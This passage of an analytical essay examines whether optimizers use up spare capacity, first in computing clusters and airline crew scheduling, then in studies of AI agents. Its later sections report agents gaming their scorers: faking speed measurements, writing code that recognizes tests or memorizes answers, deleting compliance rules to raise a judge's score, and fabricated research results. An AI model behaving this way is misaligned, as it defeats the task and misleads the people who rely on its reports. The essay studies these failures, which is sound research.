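A shared pool of memory works well only if demands don't all rise together. If 100 virtual machines share a 20 GB pool and some event makes each of them need an extra gigabyte, the pool is 80 GB short. The same event would probably fill nearby servers too, leaving nowhere to move the virtual machines. The Coach traces cover two weeks in May 2024, so they may contain few such events or none.

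A scheduler can also leave more capacity idle when its objective includes performance. Kubernetes, a widely used system for placing programs on servers, normally considers how much capacity each program requests but not how well it runs. *Beyond the Limits* (Larsson, Metsch and colleagues, 2026) compared standard Kubernetes with a version that removes a program from a server when it runs too slowly. The new version allocated 66 percent of the server's processor capacity, down from 83 percent, and the share of programs that met their performance targets rose from 65 to 98 percent.

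By this count, programs that met their targets used about 54 percent of the server under standard Kubernetes and 65 percent under the new version, even though the server was fuller under standard Kubernetes. When the new version judged each program by its average over the past minute, it removed about half as many programs, and 92 percent met their targets.

The scheduler with more information kept more slack, which counts against claim (a), that power alone produces fragility. But the main experiment used one server and relied on the assumption that any program it turned away could run elsewhere. Larsson and colleagues tested larger clusters only in simulation. If every server were full, the programs turned away would have to wait.

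### Full planes and padded schedules

Airlines have spare seats, schedule time, aircraft and crews, and no single record covers them all. The clearest change is in seats, of which American airlines filled roughly 60 percent in the late 1970s and about 85 percent by 2019. Software that forecasts bookings and adjusts fares contributed, but so did deregulation and mergers.

Airlines can use empty seats to rebook passengers whose flights are cancelled. If an airline flies 150-seat planes that are 60 percent full, the 90 passengers from a cancelled flight fit on the next two. At 85 percent full, about 128 passengers need seats and each later flight has 22 or 23 free, so the last of them wait for the sixth flight.

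Meanwhile, airlines have added slack to their timetables by scheduling more time for many flights. Official American statistics count a flight as on time if it arrives less than 15 minutes late. If a flight takes 120 minutes on a good day and 150 on a bad one, scheduling 140 minutes makes it officially on time every day. The padding can also help passengers make their connections, but it improves an airline's on-time record even when no connections are saved. The trend toward fuller planes therefore doesn't mean that airlines cut every margin, since they added slack where it improved their on-time statistics.

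The choice of objective can determine how much spare time a crew plan keeps between flights. Suppose a crew's first flight arrives 15 minutes late on average, and delays follow an exponential distribution, so longer ones are rarer. If the crew has 5 minutes to spare before its next flight, it delays that flight by an average of 10.7 minutes. With 30 minutes to spare, the average falls to 2 minutes. The extra 25 minutes cost $500 if crew time costs $20 a minute, but they save about $870 if each minute of delay costs $100. A planner scored only on crew costs would cut the spare time to 5 minutes, while one that also counted delays would choose 30.

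An airline can also protect its schedule by keeping a crew on the same aircraft when the connection is short, so that one late plane doesn't delay two flights. It can plan for crews to meet at airports where they could swap flights, or pay reserve crews to stand by. All of these measures restrict the planner or cost money on days when nothing goes wrong.

### Southwest in December 2022

Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,700 flights after a winter storm in December 2022. Other airlines also cancelled flights, but many recovered quickly. The official record doesn't establish that a schedule made too tight by an optimizer was to blame.

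At a Senate hearing in February 2023, Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, blamed the airline's holiday travel meltdown mainly on a shortage of de-icing equipment for such extreme cold and on crew-scheduling software that then couldn't keep up with the delays and cancellations (The Spokesman-Review, *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown*, 2023). He said a weather event that hit every airline became "a crew event that was unique to us" (ABC News, 2023).

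The shortage of de-icing equipment was a lack of spare capacity, though nothing in this account suggests that an optimizer caused it. The software failed because it couldn't keep up with the cancellations. When an airline cancels many flights, its crews end up in the wrong cities, and it has to work out who can legally fly which plane. Each new cancellation can spoil the plan before it is finished. Southwest needed more optimization power because it couldn't use its remaining crews without matching them to flights. More de-icing equipment would probably also have helped the software by reducing the number of cancellations.

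The pilots' union put more blame on management. Fortune (2023) reported that the union said its members had warned for years about outdated technology and crew scheduling. Its president, Casey Murray, told the hearing that Southwest struggled with nearly any disruption. The union and the company both had an interest in how people explained the collapse, so neither account is enough to establish how much crew slack the airline had.

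The federal penalty doesn't settle the question either. Southwest's $140 million penalty was for failures in refunds, flight notifications and customer service, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025). The department had also been investigating whether Southwest's schedule was unrealistic, but it closed that investigation without a finding as part of the settlement, saying it wanted quick relief for the public.

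### IndiGo in December 2025

An official inquiry did blame lost slack for later mass cancellations at IndiGo, India's largest domestic airline. IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights in three days, more than a third of its usual schedule. According to FlightGlobal, the inquiry committee found that an "overriding focus" on getting the most out of crews, aircraft and the network had significantly reduced the buffer in crew rosters. The committee listed "over-optimisation" as one cause, alongside poor preparation for new rules and weak software support.

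IndiGo knew the shock was coming. India was introducing stricter limits on pilots' duty hours in two phases, in July and November 2025, and IndiGo had assured the government that it was ready, according to an official answer to the Parliament of India. An airline can calculate whether it has enough crews before such a rule takes effect. If it has 100 crews and needs 95 on duty each day, it can absorb a 4 percent cut in the time each crew can work, but a 10 percent cut leaves it five crews short.

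AirInsight quotes the regulator's finding that rosters were "designed to maximise duty periods" and left minimal margins for recovery. This fits claim (b) or (c), because IndiGo pursued high utilization and gave too little weight to recovering from disruption. The finding doesn't show how much the damage increased because of better planning tools. The committee blamed both deficiencies in the software and the managers' choice of what to maximize. The government then told the airline to add reserve crews, which made part of the unprotected margin a requirement.

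### The law of stretched systems

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people and automation cope with trouble, describes what he calls the law of stretched systems. Every system operates close to capacity, and when an improvement creates room, people use it to do more work or work faster. A hospital that gets a faster scanner, for example, books more patients instead of leaving gaps between appointments. It treats more people, but an emergency disrupts the day as much as before.

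Google's records partly fit the idea that automated scheduling reduced spare capacity. Between 2011 and 2019, the average number of jobs submitted to a cluster rose from 964 to 3,360 an hour, although the clusters had about the same number of machines. Tirmazi and colleagues say that better scheduling let engineers place more work on the same machines, so Google had to buy fewer new ones. Google could have bought as many machines as before and kept a larger reserve. However, important jobs rarely lost tasks in 2019, so the higher submission rate did not obviously make them more fragile.

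Google's engineers chose to use the improvement this way. When they tuned Autopilot's weights, they looked for settings with much higher utilization and about the same number of overruns, or slightly fewer. With the same forecasts, they could have kept utilization unchanged and aimed for far fewer overruns. Autopilot would have followed either target, so the law mainly describes the people who choose the targets and the pressure on them to cut costs.

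The optimizer still matters because it determines which targets people can choose. Google's charges for reserved memory had always rewarded lower limits, but they had little effect until software could adjust thousands of jobs at once. An airline can't plan for 5-minute connections throughout its network without tools that can find such a plan. Once better tools make tighter targets possible, a firm whose rivals adopt them may feel it has to follow.

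People can also choose to keep a margin. Owners of Google jobs can tell Autopilot to raise a job's limits so that the job can immediately take over the work of a copy in another cluster. Tirmazi and colleagues suggest that preparing for disasters may be one reason average use of Google's machines remains fairly low. If three clusters share work that any two must be able to handle, each can be at most two-thirds full on an ordinary day, however good the scheduling software becomes.

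## Do current AI agents run down margins their instructions leave out?

An AI agent built on a language model reads written instructions and chooses its own steps, so it resembles the warehouse planner told to cut storage costs more than it resembles Google's scheduler, which follows formulas its engineers wrote. Yet few experiments test whether such agents run down margins their instructions leave out, as in the sale of the spare pallets.

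That planner could have lowered its reported costs by deleting the pallets from the stock records instead of selling them. This would have exploited the scorer, the procedure that turns the planner's work into a score, but it would have saved nothing and left the buffer on the shelves. Either act would show that the planner puts its score ahead of what the company wants, but the company loses slack only if the planner sells the pallets. Most of the evidence on current agents is about agents exploiting scorers.

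### Holding a quantity near its target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep quantities within limits over many steps. It ran two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten times each per task, with 100 steps per run. After every step, the model saw a separate reward for each goal.

Both models usually kept a single quantity near its target despite random changes to it. With two such quantities, both models sometimes began well and then kept adding to one. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then let the second climb until it ended 227 above its target. In another, the amounts it added grew by about 5 at a time, and the second quantity finished almost 11,000 above its target. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta,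 says that models usually don't recover once this starts.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these patterns by reading the logs. Some runs went well from start to finish, and the paper gives no overall failure rates, so the published examples show that the drift happens but not how often.

### Was the drift optimization?

The rewards in these tasks penalized excess. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but once a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. Crossing the limit by one unit therefore brought a penalty of 110 points. A good optimizer would have stayed some way inside the limit, since a random change could push the quantity across it. Near the end of the runaway run, GPT-4o mini added 325 units, earning 325 points on a step when the penalty was about 110,000.

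Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it had to divide ten units per step between two totals. The reward for each total grew more slowly as the total rose, and the model lost points for letting the two drift apart. In one run, it put every unit into the first total from step 11 on, so that total ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. The last ten units earned about 1 point, but in the second total they would have earned about 6 and reduced the penalty by 10.

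Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that these failures resemble specification gaming, in which an agent meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. They also note a difference, which is that here the behaviour people wanted also earned the most reward. A stronger optimizer of the same rewards would therefore have kept both quantities in range, so the results don't support claim (a), that power alone produces fragility.

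The models might still have been maximizing something other than the reward. One hypothesis in the paper is that training leaves models with a habit of maximizing, which returns when they are uncertain. Another is that training adds different goals together in fixed proportions, which favours extreme solutions like the corners of a linear program. A third is that models increasingly copy their own recent actions. Hiding the earlier steps, which the models don't need for the tasks, could test this third hypothesis. If the drift then stopped, copying would be the likely cause.

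Results from a task about harvesting a renewable resource give some support to the copying explanation. In one run, GPT-4o mini settled into a repeating cycle of taking 2, 3 and 4 units, even after the stock had reached its maximum of 20. By the paper's regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 units every step without reducing the stock, so it harvested less than its objective called for. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth. A general drive to use up margins would not explain both results.

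### An optimizer that deleted tax rules

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case closer to the warehouse. An automated optimizer rewrote the instructions of an agent in a contract-review system to raise the agent's score. A second language model judged the agent's answers by comparing them with labels based on human reviewers' decisions.

A bug in the labeling software marked a contract as compliant whenever its record lacked a certain phrase, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One contract lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The agent correctly objected, but the judge counted this as an error because the contract was labeled compliant. The optimizer then removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions. The agent's score improved even though it had become worse at reviewing contracts.

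The judge applied the label it had, so the fault was in the data. The optimizer didn't need unusual power to do the damage, because deleting a rule is an easy change to find. This fits claim (c), that the objective explains the harm and power only affects how soon it comes. Unlike the planner's objective in the pallet case, which gave no credit for spare stock, this score penalized the tax rules.

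Whether a rule survives this kind of optimization depends on how many test cases involve it. Suppose only one contract in a set of 20 involves tax, and it is mislabeled. Deleting the tax rules raises the score from 19 to 20. If the set also includes two correctly labeled tax cases, the deletion gains one point and loses two, so the optimizer keeps the rules. A rule that protects against a rare problem is likely to have few test cases, so a single wrong label can be enough for the optimizer to delete it.

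Wahi recommends several automatic checks, including one that reverses any change lowering the share of cases passed. That check cannot catch a deletion like this one, because the deletion raises that share when the label is wrong, so somebody has to compare the label with the contract.

Wahi's other examples mostly involve exploiting the scorer. In one, the optimizer told the agent to fill its explanations with terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23 to 80 percent, but the agent got no better at finding violations. Wahi is the only author, the systems are private, and most of the test sets have fewer than 20 cases, so outsiders can't check the incidents or estimate how common they are.

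### Faster servers, real and faked

*InferenceBench* (2026) gave agents two hours to make a language model run faster on one graphics processor. It tested 15 combinations of model and agent software in 180 runs. The score was the speedup over a simple baseline, with no upper limit. Each agent's finished server had to keep at least 95 percent of the original model's accuracy on 500 questions, and there was a separate check for cheating.

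That check flagged 11 of the 180 runs, or 6 percent. One server reported producing each token (a word or piece of a word) in 6.4 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel two metres, because the agent had interfered with the measurement. Another trick was to send a fake first token immediately to shorten the measured wait for an answer.

The accuracy rule set a minimum score and gave no credit for exceeding it. The original model answered 128 questions correctly, and the server with the 6.4-nanosecond claim answered 122, the lowest passing score. This looks like an optimizer using up an unprotected margin, but a single run could land there by chance. In another 23 runs, accuracy fell below the minimum. Some agents may have given up too much accuracy for speed, for instance by storing the model's numbers less precisely, while others may have made mistakes.

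More time didn't reliably help Claude Opus 4.5. When researchers gave it between one and eight hours, its average speedup rose from 2.4 to 3.4 after two hours, then fell to 3.2. *InferenceBench* attributes the decline partly to more failed or invalid runs, including some flagged for cheating. This fits the pattern in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where further optimization stopped helping, but many of the failures were ordinary breakdowns.

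Agents also neglected to keep a backup of a working setup, a buffer that takes very little effort and serves their own objective. A server that didn't work at the deadline counted as no improvement, yet some agents replaced a good setup with a broken one. If the researchers had scored each run by the best working server measured along the way, Claude Opus 4.6's speedup would have doubled from 3.9 to 7.8.

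A revised prompt told agents to change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. With it, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of 12 runs instead of 5. Because the revision made several changes at once, we can't tell how much reserving the 15 minutes helped. The original score already penalized a broken server, so the failures came from poor planning rather than an omission in the objective.

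These agents were also weak optimizers in one respect, because the typical run tried only one set of non-default settings for the server software. A standard search program that tried many combinations in the same two hours achieved a speedup of 11.5, compared with 8.1 for the best agent. The program could choose only among documented settings, which left it little room to fake the measurements. It still outperformed the agents, so limiting an optimizer's options doesn't always reduce performance.

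### How often models cheat on coding tasks

Programmers check code with automated tests, which are a proxy for whether a program does what its users need. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered these tests to contradict the written task description and told models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by cheating. With one expected answer changed in each task, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on realistic software projects and 2.9 percent of the time on self-contained puzzles. On projects whose tests contradicted each other, it passed 54 percent of the time.

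How often the models cheated depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Every version forbade changing the tests, but when the instructions said little more than that, GPT-5 still cheated up to 92 percent of the time on puzzles with contradictory tests. Models found other ways to pass, such as writing code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer it expected. The patches for the pump parts ran into the same weakness of bans. The strictest version also told the model to stop and report a flawed test instead of writing code to pass it, and GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1 percent. On the software projects, strict wording helped less, but giving GPT-5 a way to hand the task back to a person cut its rate from 54 to 9 percent.

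*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that they could complete honestly. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the written description required. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. The largest gaps between visible and hidden test results appeared on larger programs, and longer searches sometimes widened the gap.

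The 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its abilities were hard to measure. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers none of its estimates for Sol robust. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, but doesn't give the rate. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating and fabricated research results in its own documentation.

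Yuntao Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, examined models in an environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model still looked for an existing solution on some tasks, mostly the hardest ones. Gui interprets this as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers were available. If so, how much a model cheats depends partly on what its training rewarded, and a more capable model trained without available answers might cheat less.

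### Does cheating rise with capability?

The results point in different directions.

| Source | What it measured | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that no honest solution can pass | Generally higher in more capable models, but lower in newer Claude models than in an older one |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Smaller in more capable models, but never zero |
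| METR | Cheating detected on software tasks | Highest in GPT-5.6 Sol, which was probably not the most capable model |

The last entry is based on a comparison in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, which puts Sol's 11-hour result about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That result counts every attempt to cheat as a failure, but Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

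Part of the disagreement comes from what the tests count. A weak model can fail hidden tests simply because it writes poor programs, so a smaller gap in a stronger model may reflect better programming. More capable models also have less need to cheat. Suppose one model solves 50 percent of its tasks honestly and cheats on 20 percent of the rest, while a stronger one solves 90 percent honestly and cheats on 60 percent of the rest. The stronger model cheats on 6 percent of all tasks and the weaker one on 10 percent, even though the stronger model is three times as likely to cheat on a task it can't solve honestly. *ImpossibleBench* uses tasks that can't be passed honestly, which may be why it finds more cheating among capable models.

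Like the agents Pan and colleagues studied, some of these models used their ability to exploit a flaw in the score. But the newer Claude models and the effect of GPT-5's instructions show that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. None of these tests measured whether an agent used up stock, cash or capacity that someone would need later.

### Agents that manage stock and cash

*AIM-Bench* (2025) has language models manage stock in five simulated supply chains and tests them for biases common among human managers. For example, people often order too close to average demand, even when running out costs far more than having stock left over. In the earlier example, where the shop should hold a buffer of 134 units, a manager who went only halfway from average demand to the best order would hold 67. An agent that had learned this habit from human writing would lose half the buffer because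 of bias, and better optimization would restore it.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compares agents that order stock on their own with agents that receive a recommendation from a standard formula and may override it. The formula assumes that demand follows a stable pattern and that deliveries arrive on time. An agent that noticed late deliveries could order more than the formula suggests, adding a buffer that the formula left out. But an override could also remove a buffer that the formula had set correctly.

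GPT-4o made a simpler mistake in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026). It advised a business with room for 80 units to reorder whenever its stock fell to 89 or below, and to bring it up to 80. Taken literally, the rule would have the business constantly restock, so the error leans toward too much stock. The paper found that costs were lower when the language model gathered the information and a separate program did the calculations.

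Pihlakas and colleagues reprint the abstracts of two other studies, both involving cash. In Vending-Bench, by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, agents run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. An agent needs spare cash to survive such mistakes, and its objective already gives it a reason to keep some.

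Seungpil Lee and colleagues had models play slot machines. Bankruptcies rose substantially when the models could choose their own targets and bet sizes, so agents with more control did use up a real reserve more often. But slot machines normally pay out less than players put in, so an agent that was good at maximizing its money would stop playing. More control can lead a poor decision maker to use up a buffer that a better one would have kept.

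In all these settings the agent's own results suffer when stock or cash runs out, so none of them tests whether agents run down a margin their instructions leave out. Researchers could test this in a simulation of the pump-parts warehouse. They would tell agents only to cut storage costs and fill orders, keep every delivery on time during the run, and include staff who could explain the spare pallets if asked. Comparing the stock records with the simulated shelves would distinguish agents that faked the saving from those that sold the pallets. Researchers could also use models of different ability to make the comparison of weaker and stronger planners described at the start, and see whether stronger agents sell more of the buffer or are more likely to ask what it is for.
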